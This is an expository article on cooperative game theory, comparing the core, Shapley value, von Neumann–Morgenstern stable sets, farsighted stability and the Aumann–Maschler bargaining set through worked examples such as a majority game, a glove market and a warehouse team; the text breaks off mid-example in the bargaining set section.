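# The Stable Set, Bargaining Set, Kernel and Nucleolus: Four Ways to Divide the Gains of Cooperation, and What They Say About Fairness

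## Cooperative games, coalitions and complaints

Cooperative game theory studies groups whose members can make binding agreements. It starts from what each group could earn by working together, and its main problem is how to divide the earnings. Suppose three workers clear a warehouse and move 36 pallets, at a fixed rate of pay per pallet. Without the third worker, the first two would have moved 26. The third, working alone, would have moved 4. If the three split the pay equally, each is paid for 12 pallets. The first two then have grounds to object, because together they are paid for 24 pallets and could have been paid for 26 without the third.

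A solution concept, or solution for short, is a general rule that picks out acceptable ways to divide the gains in any problem of this kind. Kalai (2007), in *Games in Coalitional Form*, observes that such a problem is a technical question in accounting when the players are divisions of a corporation, and a question of social justice when it concerns how people behave in society.

The two best-known solutions are the core, which contains the divisions that give no subgroup a reason to leave, and the Shapley value, which divides the gains according to what players add. Four alternatives are the stable set, introduced by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944; the bargaining set, by Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler in 1964; the kernel, by Morton Davis and Maschler in 1965; and the nucleolus, by David Schmeidler in 1969. All of them are based on the amount each subgroup could have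 earned by itself.

### Players, coalitions and worth

Let N = {1, 2, …, n} be the set of players. A coalition is any non-empty group S of players, and the grand coalition is N itself. The worth v(S) is the total that coalition S can obtain by itself. The function v is called the characteristic function of the game, and it assigns zero to the empty set. Three players can form seven coalitions, and ten can form 1,023.

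In practice, someone has to calculate the worths. Kalai's example is three municipalities, E, W and S, that need water purification plants. Building separately would cost them 20, 30 and 50 million dollars respectively, while one plant for all three would cost 80 million. A joint plant would cost 40 million for E and W, 60 million for E and S, and 80 million for W and S. We can turn these costs into a game by defining a coalition's worth as the amount its members save by building together. E and W save 10 million, E and S save 10 million, W and S save nothing, and all three together save 20 million. Dividing the 80 million dollar cost then means dividing the 20 million in savings.

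Adding up savings in this way presupposes transferable utility: a coalition's worth can go to its members in any proportion, as money can. In symbols, S can bring about any payoffs to its members that satisfy

Σ xᵢ ≤ v(S), summing over the players i in S.

Lloyd Shapley adopted this assumption from von Neumann and Morgenstern when he proposed his value in *A value for n-person games* (1953). He also assumed that the characteristic function represents a game adequately. This is a strong assumption, because a single number per coalition leaves out who moves first, who knows what, and how outsiders might affect the coalition's earnings. Serrano (2007) points out in *Cooperative Games* that the standard model assumes outsiders cannot prevent a coalition from reaching its worth. That is reasonable for the warehouse but doubtful for a cartel whose profits depend on whether its rivals also combine.

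Two properties of v will matter repeatedly. A game is superadditive if

v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) whenever S and T have no member in common,

so that two separate coalitions never lose by merging. In such a game no way of breaking up the players earns more in total than the grand coalition does, and it makes sense to concentrate on dividing v(N). A game is convex if, for every player i and all coalitions S inside T that do not contain i,

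v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ≤ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T).

In a convex game, a player adds at least as much to a larger coalition as to a smaller one inside it, so the incentive to join grows with the coalition.

Three small games are enough to show most of what separates the solutions.

| Game | v(1) | v(2) | v(3) | v(12) | v(13) | v(23) | v(123) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority game | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
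| Glove market | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Warehouse team | 10 | 10 | 4 | 26 | 16 | 16 | 36 |

In the majority game, any two of the three players can take the whole prize. Kalai gives the example of a parliament in which a bill needs 50 votes and three parties hold 12, 38 and 49. Any two parties can pass a bill and none can pass one alone, so the three are in identical positions despite their different sizes. In the glove market, players 1 and 2 each hold a left glove, player 3 holds the only right glove, and a pair is worth 1. The warehouse team, whose payoffs are measured in pallets, comes from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026). All three games are superadditive, but only the warehouse team is convex. Player 3, for example, adds 4 pallets alone, 6 on joining either of the others and 10 on joining both.

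### Imputations and excess

A proposed division is a list of payoffs x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and x(S) is the total it pays the members of S. The division is a pre-imputation if x(N) = v(N), that is, if it pays out exactly what the grand coalition earns. It is an imputation if also xᵢ ≥ v({i}) for every player i, so that nobody gets less than they could get alone. Few people would dispute either requirement, but together they still allow many divisions. In the majority game, for example, every division of the prize into three non-negative shares is an imputation.

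To go further one has to look at coalitions of intermediate size, and the usual instrument is the excess of a coalition S at a division x:

e(S, x) = v(S) − x(S).

The excess is what the members of S could earn by themselves minus what they receive. A positive excess is a credible complaint, because the members could leave and have more to share. If the excess is negative, its size is the amount they would lose by leaving. At the equal split of the warehouse pay, players 1 and 2 have an excess of 26 − 24 = 2, while players 1 and 3 have an excess of 16 − 24 = −8. Some writers reverse the sign. Iñarra, Serrano and Shimomura (2019), in *The Nucleolus, the Kernel, and the Bargaining Set*, subtract the worth from the payment and interpret the result as the coalition's welfare, so a larger number means the coalition is better off.

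### The core

The core is the set of pre-imputations at which no coalition has a positive excess:

x(N) = v(N), and e(S, x) ≤ 0 for every coalition S.

The idea of the core is older than game theory. Serrano traces it to the economist Francis Edgeworth, who in 1881 wrote of "final settlements" among traders, and to Donald Gillies, who restated it for games in the 1950s. It is appealing because, when people are free to combine as they like, only a division in the core gives no group a reason to leave.

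The warehouse team's core is large. Players 1 and 2 could get 26 without player 3, so player 3 can get at most 36 − 26 = 10, and he will not accept less than the 4 he could get alone. By the same reasoning, players 1 and 2 must each get between 10 and 20. Every division of the 36 pallets within those limits is in the core, and together these divisions form a hexagon with corners such as (10, 16, 10) and (20, 12, 4). Player 1 gets twice as much at the second corner as at the first, and no coalition has a complaint at either, so the core alone does not settle how the team should divide the pallets.

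The glove market has the opposite problem. Suppose the players agree on (0.2, 0, 0.8). Player 2 can offer to pair up with player 3 and let her keep 0.9, and both of them gain. Player 1 could then undercut player 2, and this continues for as long as either owner of a left glove earns anything. In the core, the coalitions {1, 3} and {2, 3} must each receive at least 1. Since all three players have only 1 between them, players 1 and 2 must both get nothing, so the core is the single point (0, 0, 1).

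This result is sensible as an account of price competition but odd as a description of who made the pair of gloves, because the right glove is worthless without a left one. It also holds in large markets. With 1,000 right gloves and 1,001 left ones, every left-glove holder still gets nothing in the core, because the others could make all 1,000 pairs without that holder. With one fewer left glove, the core includes a division that gives everybody 1/2.

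The core of the majority game is empty. Each pair would have to receive at least 1, and adding the three requirements counts every player twice, so the total would have to be at least 1.5, but only 1 is available. Some pair can therefore improve on any agreement. Serrano shows the same instability in a parliament of 100 seats, where one party has 35 and five others have 13 each. The five small parties can shut out the large one and take 0.2 each. The large party can then offer two of them 1/3 each and keep 1/3 for itself, but another coalition can improve on that agreement too.

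Olga Bondareva and Shapley found, independently, the exact condition under which a core exists. Imagine that players can divide their time among several coalitions, each of which earns its worth in proportion to the time it operates. A schedule of this sort gives each coalition S a weight λ(S) ≥ 0 such that, for every player, the weights of the coalitions containing that player add up to 1. The core is non-empty if and only if no schedule earns more than the grand coalition:

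Σ λ(S) v(S) ≤ v(N) for every such set of weights.

If each pair in the majority game operates half the time, the three pairs together earn 3/2, which is more than the 1 that the grand coalition earns.

When the core is empty one can still ask for the division that comes nearest to it. Maschler, Peleg and Shapley (1977), in *Geometric Properties of the Kernel, Nucleolus, and Related Solution Concepts*, worked with the strong ε-core, the set of pre-imputations at which no proper coalition (any coalition other than N) has an excess above ε. One can think of ε as a fee that a coalition must pay in order to leave. If the fee is high enough, some division is always safe. Lower it as far as possible without emptying the set, and what remains is the least core, the set of pre-imputations x that attain

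min over x of max over S ≠ N of e(S, x).

The least core therefore minimizes the largest complaint. *On extensions of the core and the anticore of transferable utility games* describes it equivalently as the intersection of all non-empty ε-cores. In the majority game, each player belongs to two of the three pairs, so the pairs' payoffs add up to 2. The worst-paid pair then gets at most 2/3 and has an excess of at least 1/3. Only the equal split achieves this minimum, so the least core is the single point (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). When the core is not empty, it contains the least core, which can also have many points.

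### The Shapley value

Shapley took another route. Imagine that the players arrive one at a time, in random order, and that each collects whatever he or she adds to the worth of those already present. The Shapley value of a player is the average of these marginal contributions over all n! orders of arrival:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summing over every S, the empty set included, that does not contain i.

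Here |S| is the number of players in S, and the first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before player i.

Shapley began with four conditions on a rule that gives each game a single division. The payoffs must add up to v(N). Players who contribute the same to every coalition must receive the same. A player who contributes nothing to any coalition must receive nothing. If two games are added together, each player's payoff in the combined game must be the sum of their payoffs in the separate games. The only rule that meets all four conditions gives each player the average of their marginal contributions. Serrano finds this surprising, since only the condition on players who contribute nothing even suggests marginal contributions. He also considers the addition condition the weakest of the four ethically and treats it as a mathematical convenience.

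In the majority game the players are interchangeable, so the value is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). In the glove market, player 3 adds 1 in the four of the six orders where she does not arrive first. Player 1 adds 1 only in the order 3, 1, 2, and player 2 only in the order 3, 2, 1, so the value is (1/6, 1/6, 2/3).

For the warehouse team the six orders of arrival produce six different divisions:

| Order of arrival | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
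|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 10 | 16 | 10 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 10 | 20 | 6 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 16 | 10 | 10 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 20 | 10 | 6 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 12 | 20 | 4 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 20 | 12 | 4 |
| Average | 14.67 | 14.67 | 6.67 |

These six divisions are also the six corners of the core. Shapley (1965), in *Notes on N-Person Games VII*, proved that in every convex game the value is the centre of gravity of the core's corners. So for the warehouse team, someone who cares about stability and someone who cares about contribution can agree on the same pay scale.

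Outside convex games, a group may have to choose between the Shapley value and the core. The Shapley value always exists and is always a single division, and in the glove market it gives the left-glove holders something. But players 1 and 3 together receive 5/6 there and could get 1 by themselves, so they have an excess of 1/6, as do players 2 and 3. Shapley's four conditions don't refer to such complaints. In Garrido-Merchán's view, the Shapley value addresses what a player contributes on average, while the core addresses what a player can insist on. That seems right, but a group may want an answer that takes coalitions' complaints seriously and is still useful when the core is empty or too large to help. The four alternatives meet this need in different ways. Much of the dispute about them concerns what they give up in exchange, in particular any firm link between pay and contribution.

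### Prediction and fairness

A solution can be a prediction of where bargaining will end or a judgment about how the players ought to divide the proceeds. Serrano uses the core as his example of the first and the Shapley value as his example of the second, and he adds that authors disagree about how to classify solutions. If people in a laboratory regularly settle on divisions outside the core, that is evidence against the core as a prediction, but not against the claim that a coalition deserves at least its worth. A judgment about fairness also needs a reason to treat the worths as morally relevant, since v is the same whether player 3 holds the only right glove through hard work or through luck.

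The classification is loose partly because one formula can have both kinds of support. Serrano describes a bargaining procedure by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell that leads self-interested players to the Shapley value. A player chosen at random proposes a division, which takes effect if everyone accepts. If anyone refuses, the proposer may have to leave with nothing, in which case the others bargain over what they can earn without him.

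In the simplest version, a rejected proposer always leaves. When player 3 proposes in the glove market, the other two know that without her they would have two left gloves and no income, so they accept 0 and she keeps 1. When player 1 proposes, the others know that if they refuse, they will have a pair worth 1 and can each expect half of it, so player 1 must offer each of them 1/2 and keeps nothing. The same holds for player 2. Since each player is equally likely to propose, player 3 can expect (1 + 1/2 + 1/2)/3 = 2/3, and the other two (0 + 0 + 1/2)/3 = 1/6 each. These are the Shapley payoffs, though no player was trying to be fair. They depend on the rules of the procedure, and real negotiators seldom have to leave after a rejected offer.

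The nucleolus can also be read in two ways. Iñarra and colleagues first present it as an egalitarian principle that gives equal concern to coalitions rather than individuals. After reviewing the axioms that characterise it, they conclude that it is more closely connected to the kind of stability that defines the core.

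## The von Neumann–Morgenstern stable set

Even when every division of the gains is open to some objection, a group may have settled views about which divisions are acceptable. Von Neumann and Morgenstern based the first general solution for cooperative games on this idea. They called it a "solution", and later writers call it a stable set. It is a collection of divisions, and the acceptability of each depends on the others in the collection.

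### Domination and the two conditions

The definition starts from a comparison between two imputations. Imputation y dominates imputation x if there is a coalition S such that

y(S) ≤ v(S), and yᵢ > xᵢ for every player i in S.

An imputation y dominates x through a coalition S if every member of S prefers y to x and S can obtain its part of y on its own. For example, when player 2 undercuts player 1 in the glove market, (0, 0.1, 0.9) dominates (0.2, 0, 0.8) through players 2 and 3. Bednay (2013) points out in *Stable sets in one-seller assignment games* that y can dominate x only through a coalition with a positive excess at x. In a superadditive game, the core is the set of imputations that no other imputation dominates.

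Domination can form a cycle, unlike an ordinary ranking. In the majority game, (0, 0.6, 0.4) dominates (0.6, 0.4, 0) through players 2 and 3, and (0.4, 0, 0.6) dominates (0, 0.6, 0.4) through players 1 and 3. But (0.6, 0.4, 0) dominates (0.4, 0, 0.6) through players 1 and 2. Successive improvements therefore cannot lead to a best imputation in this game.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern looked for a set of imputations instead. A set Z is stable if it meets two conditions:

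- Internal stability: no imputation in Z dominates another imputation in Z.
- External stability: for every imputation outside Z, some imputation in Z dominates it.

Every stable set contains the core, because external stability requires a member to dominate each excluded imputation, and nothing dominates a core imputation. If the core dominates everything else, it is the only stable set, as happens in convex games such as the warehouse team. Usually a stable set also has members outside the core. An imputation y outside the stable set may dominate a member x, but then some member z dominates y.

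The definition is circular, since whether x belongs to Z depends on what else belongs to Z. The two conditions let us check whether a proposed set is stable, but they don't give a method for finding one.

### A standard of behaviour

Von Neumann and Morgenstern interpreted a stable set as a "standard of behaviour". A society usually has a range of accepted arrangements for dividing things, rather than one rigid scheme, and these arrangements differ in their details but express some common principle. Internal stability means that the standard is free of contradictions, in that no group can use one accepted arrangement to overturn another. External stability means that any arrangement that violates the standard can be discredited, because some group would prefer an accepted arrangement and has the power to get it.

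This works only if people already accept the standard. Two societies with the same resources and technology may live by different standards, so von Neumann and Morgenstern expected most games to have many stable sets and did not regard this as a defect. They also said they were looking for the balance of forces in a society, not deriving what ought to happen from principles chosen in advance.

Karmokar and Mishra (2026), in *von Neumann-Morgenstern stable sets in job matching problems*, interpret the stable set more commercially, as a menu of contracts. If someone proposes a contract that is not on the menu, a contract on the menu counters it. No contract on the menu counters another, so nobody can use the same argument to remove one.

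### The majority game

Take the three divisions in which two players share the prize equally:

F = {(1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/2, 0, 1/2), (0, 1/2, 1/2)}.

Moving from one of these to another helps one player, hurts one and leaves the third's payoff unchanged. The player who gains cannot enforce the move alone, because a single player is worth nothing, so F is internally stable. F is also externally stable. At any imputation x outside F, at least two players get less than 1/2, because if two got 1/2 or more, they would get exactly 1/2 each and x would be in F. Two players who get less than 1/2 can form a coalition and take 1/2 each, so an imputation in F dominates x.

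Suppose players 1 and 2 have agreed on (1/2, 1/2, 0), and player 3 tempts player 2 away with (0, 3/4, 1/4). Players 1 and 3 now both prefer (1/2, 0, 1/2), which would leave player 2 with nothing. Knowing this, player 2 has a reason to turn down the 3/4.

The same reasoning extends to larger voting bodies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern looked for an amount for each player such that the amounts in every minimal winning coalition (one that would lose if any member left) add up to 1. In a class of voting games, the divisions in which one such coalition forms and each member receives its amount make up a stable set. In the parliament with one party of 35 seats and five of 13, a minimal winning coalition is either the large party with two small ones or four small parties. Each small party's amount is therefore 1/4 and the large party's is 1/2, and the stable set has fifteen divisions. The core of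 this game is empty, so it gives no guidance on how much the large party's seats are worth.

F is not the majority game's only stable set. Choose a number c, at least 0 and less than 1/2, and fix player 1's payoff at c:

D(c) = all divisions (c, t, 1 − c − t), with t between 0 and 1 − c.

Players 2 and 3 bargain over the rest, and D(c) does not specify how they divide it. Within D(c), whatever one of them gains, the other loses, so no two players can both gain, and the set is internally stable. Now take an imputation x outside D(c).

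If x gives player 1 more than c, players 2 and 3 together get less than 1 − c. They can return player 1 to c and divide the difference so that both gain. If x gives player 1 less than c, at least one of the other two must get less than 1 − c, since otherwise they would together get at least 2(1 − c), which exceeds 1 when c is below 1/2. Player 1 can then keep c and give the full 1 − c to that player, so both gain. The condition that c is below 1/2 is necessary because at c = 1/2 no member of the set dominates (0, 1/2, 1/2).

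Von Neumann and Morgenstern called such sets discriminatory. With c = 0.1, player 1 is guaranteed 0.1 but is excluded from the bargaining. If player 1 tries to re-enter by offering player 2 the division (0.3, 0.7, 0), players 2 and 3 can reply with (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). All three players have identical roles in the characteristic function, so player 1's different treatment comes only from the convention.

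### The glove market as a cartel

The core of the glove market gives the two owners of left gloves nothing. Consider instead the set

C = all divisions (t/2, t/2, 1 − t), with t from 0 to 1.

Here t is the amount that player 3, who owns the right glove, gives up for a left one. One division can dominate another only through {1, 3} or {2, 3}, the only coalitions smaller than N that earn anything. Within C, player 3 gains exactly when the other two lose, so C is internally stable.

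Now take an imputation x outside C, which gives players 1 and 2 unequal amounts. Let s be their total and suppose that player 2 gets less, so x₂ < s/2. Choose t slightly below s, but large enough that t/2 > x₂. Player 2 gets more at (t/2, t/2, 1 − t) than at x, and so does player 3, who gets 1 − t instead of 1 − s. Their shares add up to 1 − t/2, which the two of them can obtain without player 1. For example, (0.05, 0.05, 0.9) dominates (0.2, 0, 0.8). C is therefore externally stable as well.

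The natural reading is that players 1 and 2 have formed a cartel. They do not undercut each other, they act as a single seller to player 3, and they split the proceeds equally. C does not determine the price. At t = 0 player 3 takes everything, which is the core, and at t = 1 the cartel takes everything. At t = 1/3 the division is the Shapley value.

Bednay found every stable set in markets of this type, where one trader on one side faces several on the other. In the glove market, his theorem gives a stable set for each rule that divides the cartel's total t between players 1 and 2, as long as the shares change continuously and neither falls when t rises. If a member's share fell when the cartel got a better price, that member and player 3 would both prefer the worse price, and the cartel would break up.

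He interprets these rules as agreements among bidders at an auction. Suppose one buyer values an item at 100, another values it at 75, and the seller has no use for it. If the buyers compete, the price is between 75 and 100 and the second buyer gets nothing. These outcomes make up the core. If the buyers form a ring, the first can pay the second not to bid. If the price then falls to 40, the ring saves the first buyer 35, since he could have bought the item for 75 without it. This is also the most that any stable set lets him pay the second buyer.

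This is the best argument for the stable set. Cartels, bidding rings and customary shares are common, but the core excludes them because it discards any division that some coalition can improve on. The stable set keeps such a division if another accepted division defeats the improvement. It also derives the cartel from the same seven coalition worths that define the core, without a separate assumption that collusion is possible.

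### Discrimination and the question of fairness

The same feature is a serious problem for anyone who wants a rule of fair division. With c = 0, the set D(c) gives one of three identical players nothing, yet it meets both conditions, as F does. In the glove market, the divisions (t, 0, 1 − t) form a stable set in which player 2 never gets anything, although players 1 and 2 own identical gloves. Owen (1970), in *The Four-Person Constant-Sum Games*, starts from the known fact that discriminatory solutions also exist in every four-person game in which the worth of any coalition and the worth of the remaining players add up to v(N).

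This may be a merit in a descriptive theory, since real societies have sustained castes and closed trades for centuries. But a convention's ability to sustain itself is no reason to think it just, and the two stability conditions provide no other reason.

One possible repair is to accept only stable sets that treat interchangeable players alike. Talamàs (2017), in *Fair Stable Sets of Simple Games*, calls such sets fair and shows how to build them for voting bodies composed of smaller voting bodies. However, they do not always exist. Lucas (1968), in *On Solutions for n-Person Games*, described an eight-person game in which no stable set has the symmetry of the characteristic function. The requirement is also weak. F is fair in this sense because any player could be the one left out, yet each of its three divisions still leaves somebody with nothing.

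A related problem is that a single observed division cannot count against the theory in either the majority game or the glove market, because every imputation in these games belongs to some stable set. In the majority game, every imputation pays somebody less than 1/2 and so belongs to one of the discriminatory sets. In the glove market, players 1 and 2 could have agreed to share in whatever proportion the imputation gives them. To test the theory, one would have to watch the same society divide the gains many times and see whether the results fit one standard.

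### Existence

Von Neumann and Morgenstern accepted that a game could have many stable sets, but they insisted that every game must have at least one. They wrote that there could be "no concessions as regards existence", and that if even one game had no stable set, the theory would need a fundamental change. They had found stable sets in every game they had considered but had no general proof.

A stable set might not exist if players cannot transfer payoffs freely. Ray and Vohra (2015), in *Supplement to "The Farsighted Stable Set"*, use a well-known example in which three people look for a roommate. In each of the pairings (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 1), the first player listed gets 3, the second gets 2, and the player left over gets nothing. The pairings dominate one another in a circle, because player 2 would leave player 1 for player 3, player 3 would leave player 2 for player 1, and player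 1 would leave player 3 for player 2.

Suppose a stable set contained the pairing of 1 and 2. The pairing of 2 and 3 dominates it, so it must be outside the set. Some member of the set must then dominate the pairing of 2 and 3, and only the pairing of 3 and 1 does. But the pairing of 1 and 2 dominates the pairing of 3 and 1, which violates internal stability. Starting from either of the other pairings leads to the same contradiction.

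With transferable utility the players have many more divisions to choose from, and for more than twenty years nobody knew whether such a game could lack a stable set. Lucas (1968) settled the question in *The Proof That a Game May Not Have a Solution* with a ten-player game. The grand coalition is worth 5, and each of the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6}, {7, 8} and {9, 10} is worth 1. The five odd-numbered players together are worth 4, and certain groups of three or four players are worth 2 or 3. A core division must give each of the five pairs exactly 1 and the odd-numbered players at least 4 in total. Many divisions do so, such as 0.9 for each odd-numbered player and 0.1 for each even-numbered one, so the core is not empty. But Lucas proved that no set of imputations meets both stability conditions.

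Lucas's game has no stable set, but its core is nonempty. *Games with No Solutions and Empty Cores*, by Lucas and Michael Rabie (1982), gives examples of games with 14 or more players that have no stable set and an empty core.

Where stable sets exist, they can be very strange. Shapley (1956), in *A Solution Containing an Arbitrary Closed Component*, concluded that there is practically no limit to their complexity. He took an n-player voting game and a certain (n − 3)-dimensional region of its imputations. For any closed subset of this region, the game has a stable set that contains the subset as a separate piece. With five players the region is two-dimensional, so if you wrote your signature in it, some stable set would include the signature. It is hard to see what principle of conduct such a set might express. Robert Aumann complained in 1985, in a passage that Karmokar and Mishra quote,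 that finding stable sets takes "a new tour de force of mathematical reasoning for each game".

Every assignment game has a stable set. In these games, buyers and sellers trade in pairs, and each possible pair has its own gain from trade. Shapley and Martin Shubik introduced them in 1972, but whether they all have stable sets remained an open question until Núñez and Rafels (2013) proved that they do in *Von Neumann–Morgenstern solutions in the assignment market*. They fixed an optimal matching of buyers to sellers, then took the union of the core of the whole game and the cores of certain smaller games compatible with that matching. This union is always stable, and it is the only stable set in which nobody pays anyone except their trading partner.

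In the glove market, if players 1 and 3 are the partners, this set consists of the divisions (t, 0, 1 − t). The equal cartel C requires third-party payments, because the owner who sells a glove has to compensate the one who doesn't. A ban on side payments therefore selects a single stable set here, but one of the discriminatory ones.

Karmokar and Mishra studied firms that hire teams of workers. The core can be empty here because a worker may be valuable only in combination with others. They proved that a stable set exists whenever there is a single most productive way to assign workers to firms, which is almost always the case. One stable set then consists of every outcome that uses this assignment and leaves nobody worse off than if they had stayed out. It places no other limit on pay within each firm.

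When several assignments tie for most productive, there may be no stable set. In one example without a stable set, there are three workers and three firms, and each firm needs a different pair of the workers to produce a surplus of 1. The example resembles the majority game, which has many stable sets, but its model does not let a firm's surplus go to anyone outside that firm, and it allows inefficient outcomes as well as efficient ones. Because of these differences in the model, the example is not a smaller version of Lucas's.

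Researchers have also made progress on stable sets in markets without money. *A characterization of the von Neumann and Morgenstern stable set* (2026) shows how to compute the stable set of a one-to-one matching market by finding the core of a smaller market derived from it. *Serial Top Trading Cycles and the Exclusion Core in Mixed-Ownership Object Allocation* (2026) proves that, for a class of object-allocation problems, a modified version of the core is a stable set.

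### Short-sighted and far-sighted players

John Harsanyi raised a different objection in 1974. A stable set may contain a division x that a coalition S can improve on by moving to y. The defence of x is that y will not last, since another coalition will replace it with an accepted division z. But S may prefer z to x, and may have moved to y to bring z about. Ordinary domination does not account for this, because it compares x only with y.

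This objection applies to the cartel in the glove market. Suppose the players are at (0.25, 0.25, 0.5), and player 3 refuses to trade. Two left gloves are worth nothing, so everyone's payoff falls to zero. All three now prefer (0.05, 0.05, 0.9) to nothing. If they agree on it, player 3's refusal has raised her payoff from 0.5 to 0.9. Both divisions belong to C, so C is not internally stable when players look ahead.

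Harsanyi proposed farsighted domination as a remedy. Division y farsightedly dominates x if a chain of moves by coalitions leads from x to y and every member of each coalition is better off at y than at the point where that coalition moves. Members may be worse off immediately after their move. A farsighted stable set meets the same two conditions as the original stable set, with farsighted domination replacing ordinary domination.

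Ray and Vohra (2013), in *The Farsighted Stable Set*, accept Harsanyi's criticism but find a flaw in his version of the stable set. Harsanyi let a coalition that moves choose the whole imputation, including outsiders' payoffs. This is harmless when only one step counts, but in a chain of moves those payoffs determine what the outsiders do next, so the coalition would be controlling their replies. Oddly, Harsanyi's stable sets each contain a single imputation, never one from the interior of the core (where every smaller coalition would strictly lose by leaving), and they can give a positive payoff to a player who contributes nothing.

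In Ray and Vohra's version, a coalition that moves chooses only its own members' payoffs, and coalitions that lose no members to it stay together with the same payoffs. They proved that under these rules every division in the interior of the core is a farsighted stable set by itself.

In the warehouse team, one division can prevail over all the others. Let the accepted division be (15, 15, 6), and suppose the workers are at (20, 12, 4). Player 2 leaves and works alone for 10. Players 1 and 3 can now move only 16 pallets, fewer than the 21 they would be paid for under the accepted division, so at least one of them gets less than the accepted share and leaves too. All three now work alone, for 10, 10 and 4, and each does better by returning to the team on the accepted terms.

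For this team, the ordinary stable set is the whole hexagon of core divisions. Far-sighted players can have a much more definite standard, but there are infinitely many such standards and the theory gives no way to choose among them, so the division remains indeterminate.

Lucas's ten-player game also has a farsighted stable set, although its core has no interior. The set can consist of a single division, which gives 0.9 to each odd-numbered player and 0.1 to each even-numbered player. In the majority game, the symmetric set F is stable whether players are short-sighted or far-sighted. The core of the glove market is not a farsighted stable set, because once everyone receives zero, players 1 and 2 gain nothing by moving to (0, 0, 1), and player 3 cannot bring about that division alone. Ray and Vohra conjectured that every game with transferable utility has a farsighted stable set, but left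 the question open.

Farsighted domination can also make players too optimistic. In the glove market, player 3 refuses to trade because she expects to return with a payoff of 0.9. But players 1 and 2 could also refuse at (0.05, 0.05, 0.9), expecting to return at (0.25, 0.25, 0.5). The definition allows each side to expect the outcome that suits it. In *Rational Expectations and Farsighted Stability*, Dutta and Vohra (2015) object to this, and also to the definition not requiring a coalition to make its best available move. They require all coalitions to have the same expectations about what follows from each position.

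Ray and Vohra (2019), in *Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set*, replied that, under certain conditions, farsighted stable sets remain stable even if coalitions must choose their best moves. Newton (2020), in *Maximality in the Farsighted Stable Set Revisited*, then found a counterexample to a lemma that their main theorem depends on. The lemma holds with the added condition that, when players are deserted by their partners, their new coalitions and payoffs do not depend on what is happening in the rest of the society.

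Much of the later work on farsighted stability, including a 2026 paper by Doğan and Ehlers, concerns matching without money. Karmokar and Mishra use the short-sighted relation for their result on teams of workers and leave the farsighted version of their labour market for future research.

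## The bargaining set

Aumann and Maschler (1964), in *The Bargaining Set for Cooperative Games*, wanted a test that applies to a single division, whereas the stable set's conditions apply to a whole collection of divisions. In their test, a player demands more from a partner and threatens to work with somebody else. The partner can answer the demand by showing that he, too, can work with others. The bargaining set consists of the divisions at which the players can answer every such demand.

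The test applies to coalitions that have already formed. In *Bargaining sets*, Aumann separates the question of which coalitions will form from that of how their members will divide what they earn, and presents the bargaining set as one approach to the question of division.

### Objections and counter-objections

Aumann and Maschler considered several versions of the idea. Davis and Maschler (1963) studied the standard one in *Existence of Stable Payoff Configurations for Cooperative Games*. It starts from a coalition structure, a partition of the players into the coalitions that have formed. Each coalition B divides exactly its own worth among its members, so x(B) = v(B), and every player gets at least what they could get alone.

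Let i and j be two members of the same coalition in the structure. An objection of i against j consists of a coalition C that contains i but not j, and payoffs y for its members, such that

y(C) = v(C), yᵢ > xᵢ, and yₖ ≥ xₖ for every k in C.

Player i gains, and the partners in C do at least as well as before. They may come from any part of the coalition structure. A counter-objection of j consists of a coalition D that contains j but not i, and payoffs z for its members, such that

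z(D) = v(D), zₖ ≥ xₖ for every k in D, and zₖ ≥ yₖ for every k in both C and D.

So player j must keep at least xⱼ, match i's offer to any partner they both want, and leave the other members of D no worse off than they are now. An objection is justified if it has no counter-objection. The bargaining set contains the divisions, each with its coalition structure, at which no player has a justified objection against another member of their own coalition.

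Naumova, in *Generalized Nucleolus, Kernels, and Bargaining Sets for Cooperative Games with Restricted Cooperation*, gives a quick way to check whether player j has a reply. Player j can use coalition D exactly when

e(D, x) ≥ Σ (yₖ − xₖ), summing over the players k in both C and D.

In words, D's excess must cover the total gains that i has promised to the members C and D share. If C and D have no members in common, D only needs an excess of at least zero. A player whose payoff equals their stand-alone worth can therefore answer any objection by acting alone.

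### Worked examples

Suppose all three players in the majority game have joined and agreed on (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Player 3 objects against player 1 by offering player 2 a payoff of 0.6 and keeping 0.4. To reply, player 1 would have to keep 0.5 and give player 2 at least 0.6, but the two of them have only 1 to share, so the objection is justified.

The poorest player can do this at any unequal division. He asks for slightly more than he has now, but less than the richest player has, and offers the rest of the prize to the third player. The richest player cannot match that offer without accepting less than he has now. At the equal split, an objector must keep more than 1/3 and so can offer a partner less than 2/3. The player left out can offer that partner 2/3 and still keep 1/3, so (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) is the only division that survives.

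The answer is different if only players 1 and 2 form a coalition. Player 3 gets nothing and cannot object, but either partner can threaten to leave with him. If player 1 gets less than player 2, he can ask for an amount between their two payoffs and offer player 3 the rest. Player 2 cannot match that offer without lowering his own payoff. The only stable division is therefore (1/2, 1/2, 0). The same reasoning applies to the other two pairs, and the three resulting divisions make up the symmetric stable set F.

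If all three players in the glove market form a coalition and player 1 gets something, players 2 and 3 get less than 1 between them, although they could make a pair of gloves worth 1 by themselves. Player 3 can object against player 1 by joining player 2 and keeping the difference. Player 1's reply would have to leave out player 3, and no coalition earns anything without her right glove. Player 3 has the same justified objection against player 2 if he gets something. The bargaining set for the three-player coalition therefore contains only (0, 0, 1), which is also the only point in the core. This excludes the cartels of left-glove owners that the stable set allows.

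Aumann uses a game between these two extremes. Players 1 and 2 can earn 1 together, players 1 and 3 can also earn 1, and players 2 and 3 can earn only 1/2. All three together earn 1, and nobody earns anything alone. Suppose players 1 and 2 have formed a pair:

- At (0.6, 0.4, 0), player 1 can offer player 3 a payoff of 0.3 and keep 0.7. Player 2 would need 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7 to match this, and has only 0.5 to work with.
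- At (0.9, 0.1, 0), player 2 can offer player 3 a payoff of 0.3 and keep 0.2. Player 1 would need 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2 and has only 1.
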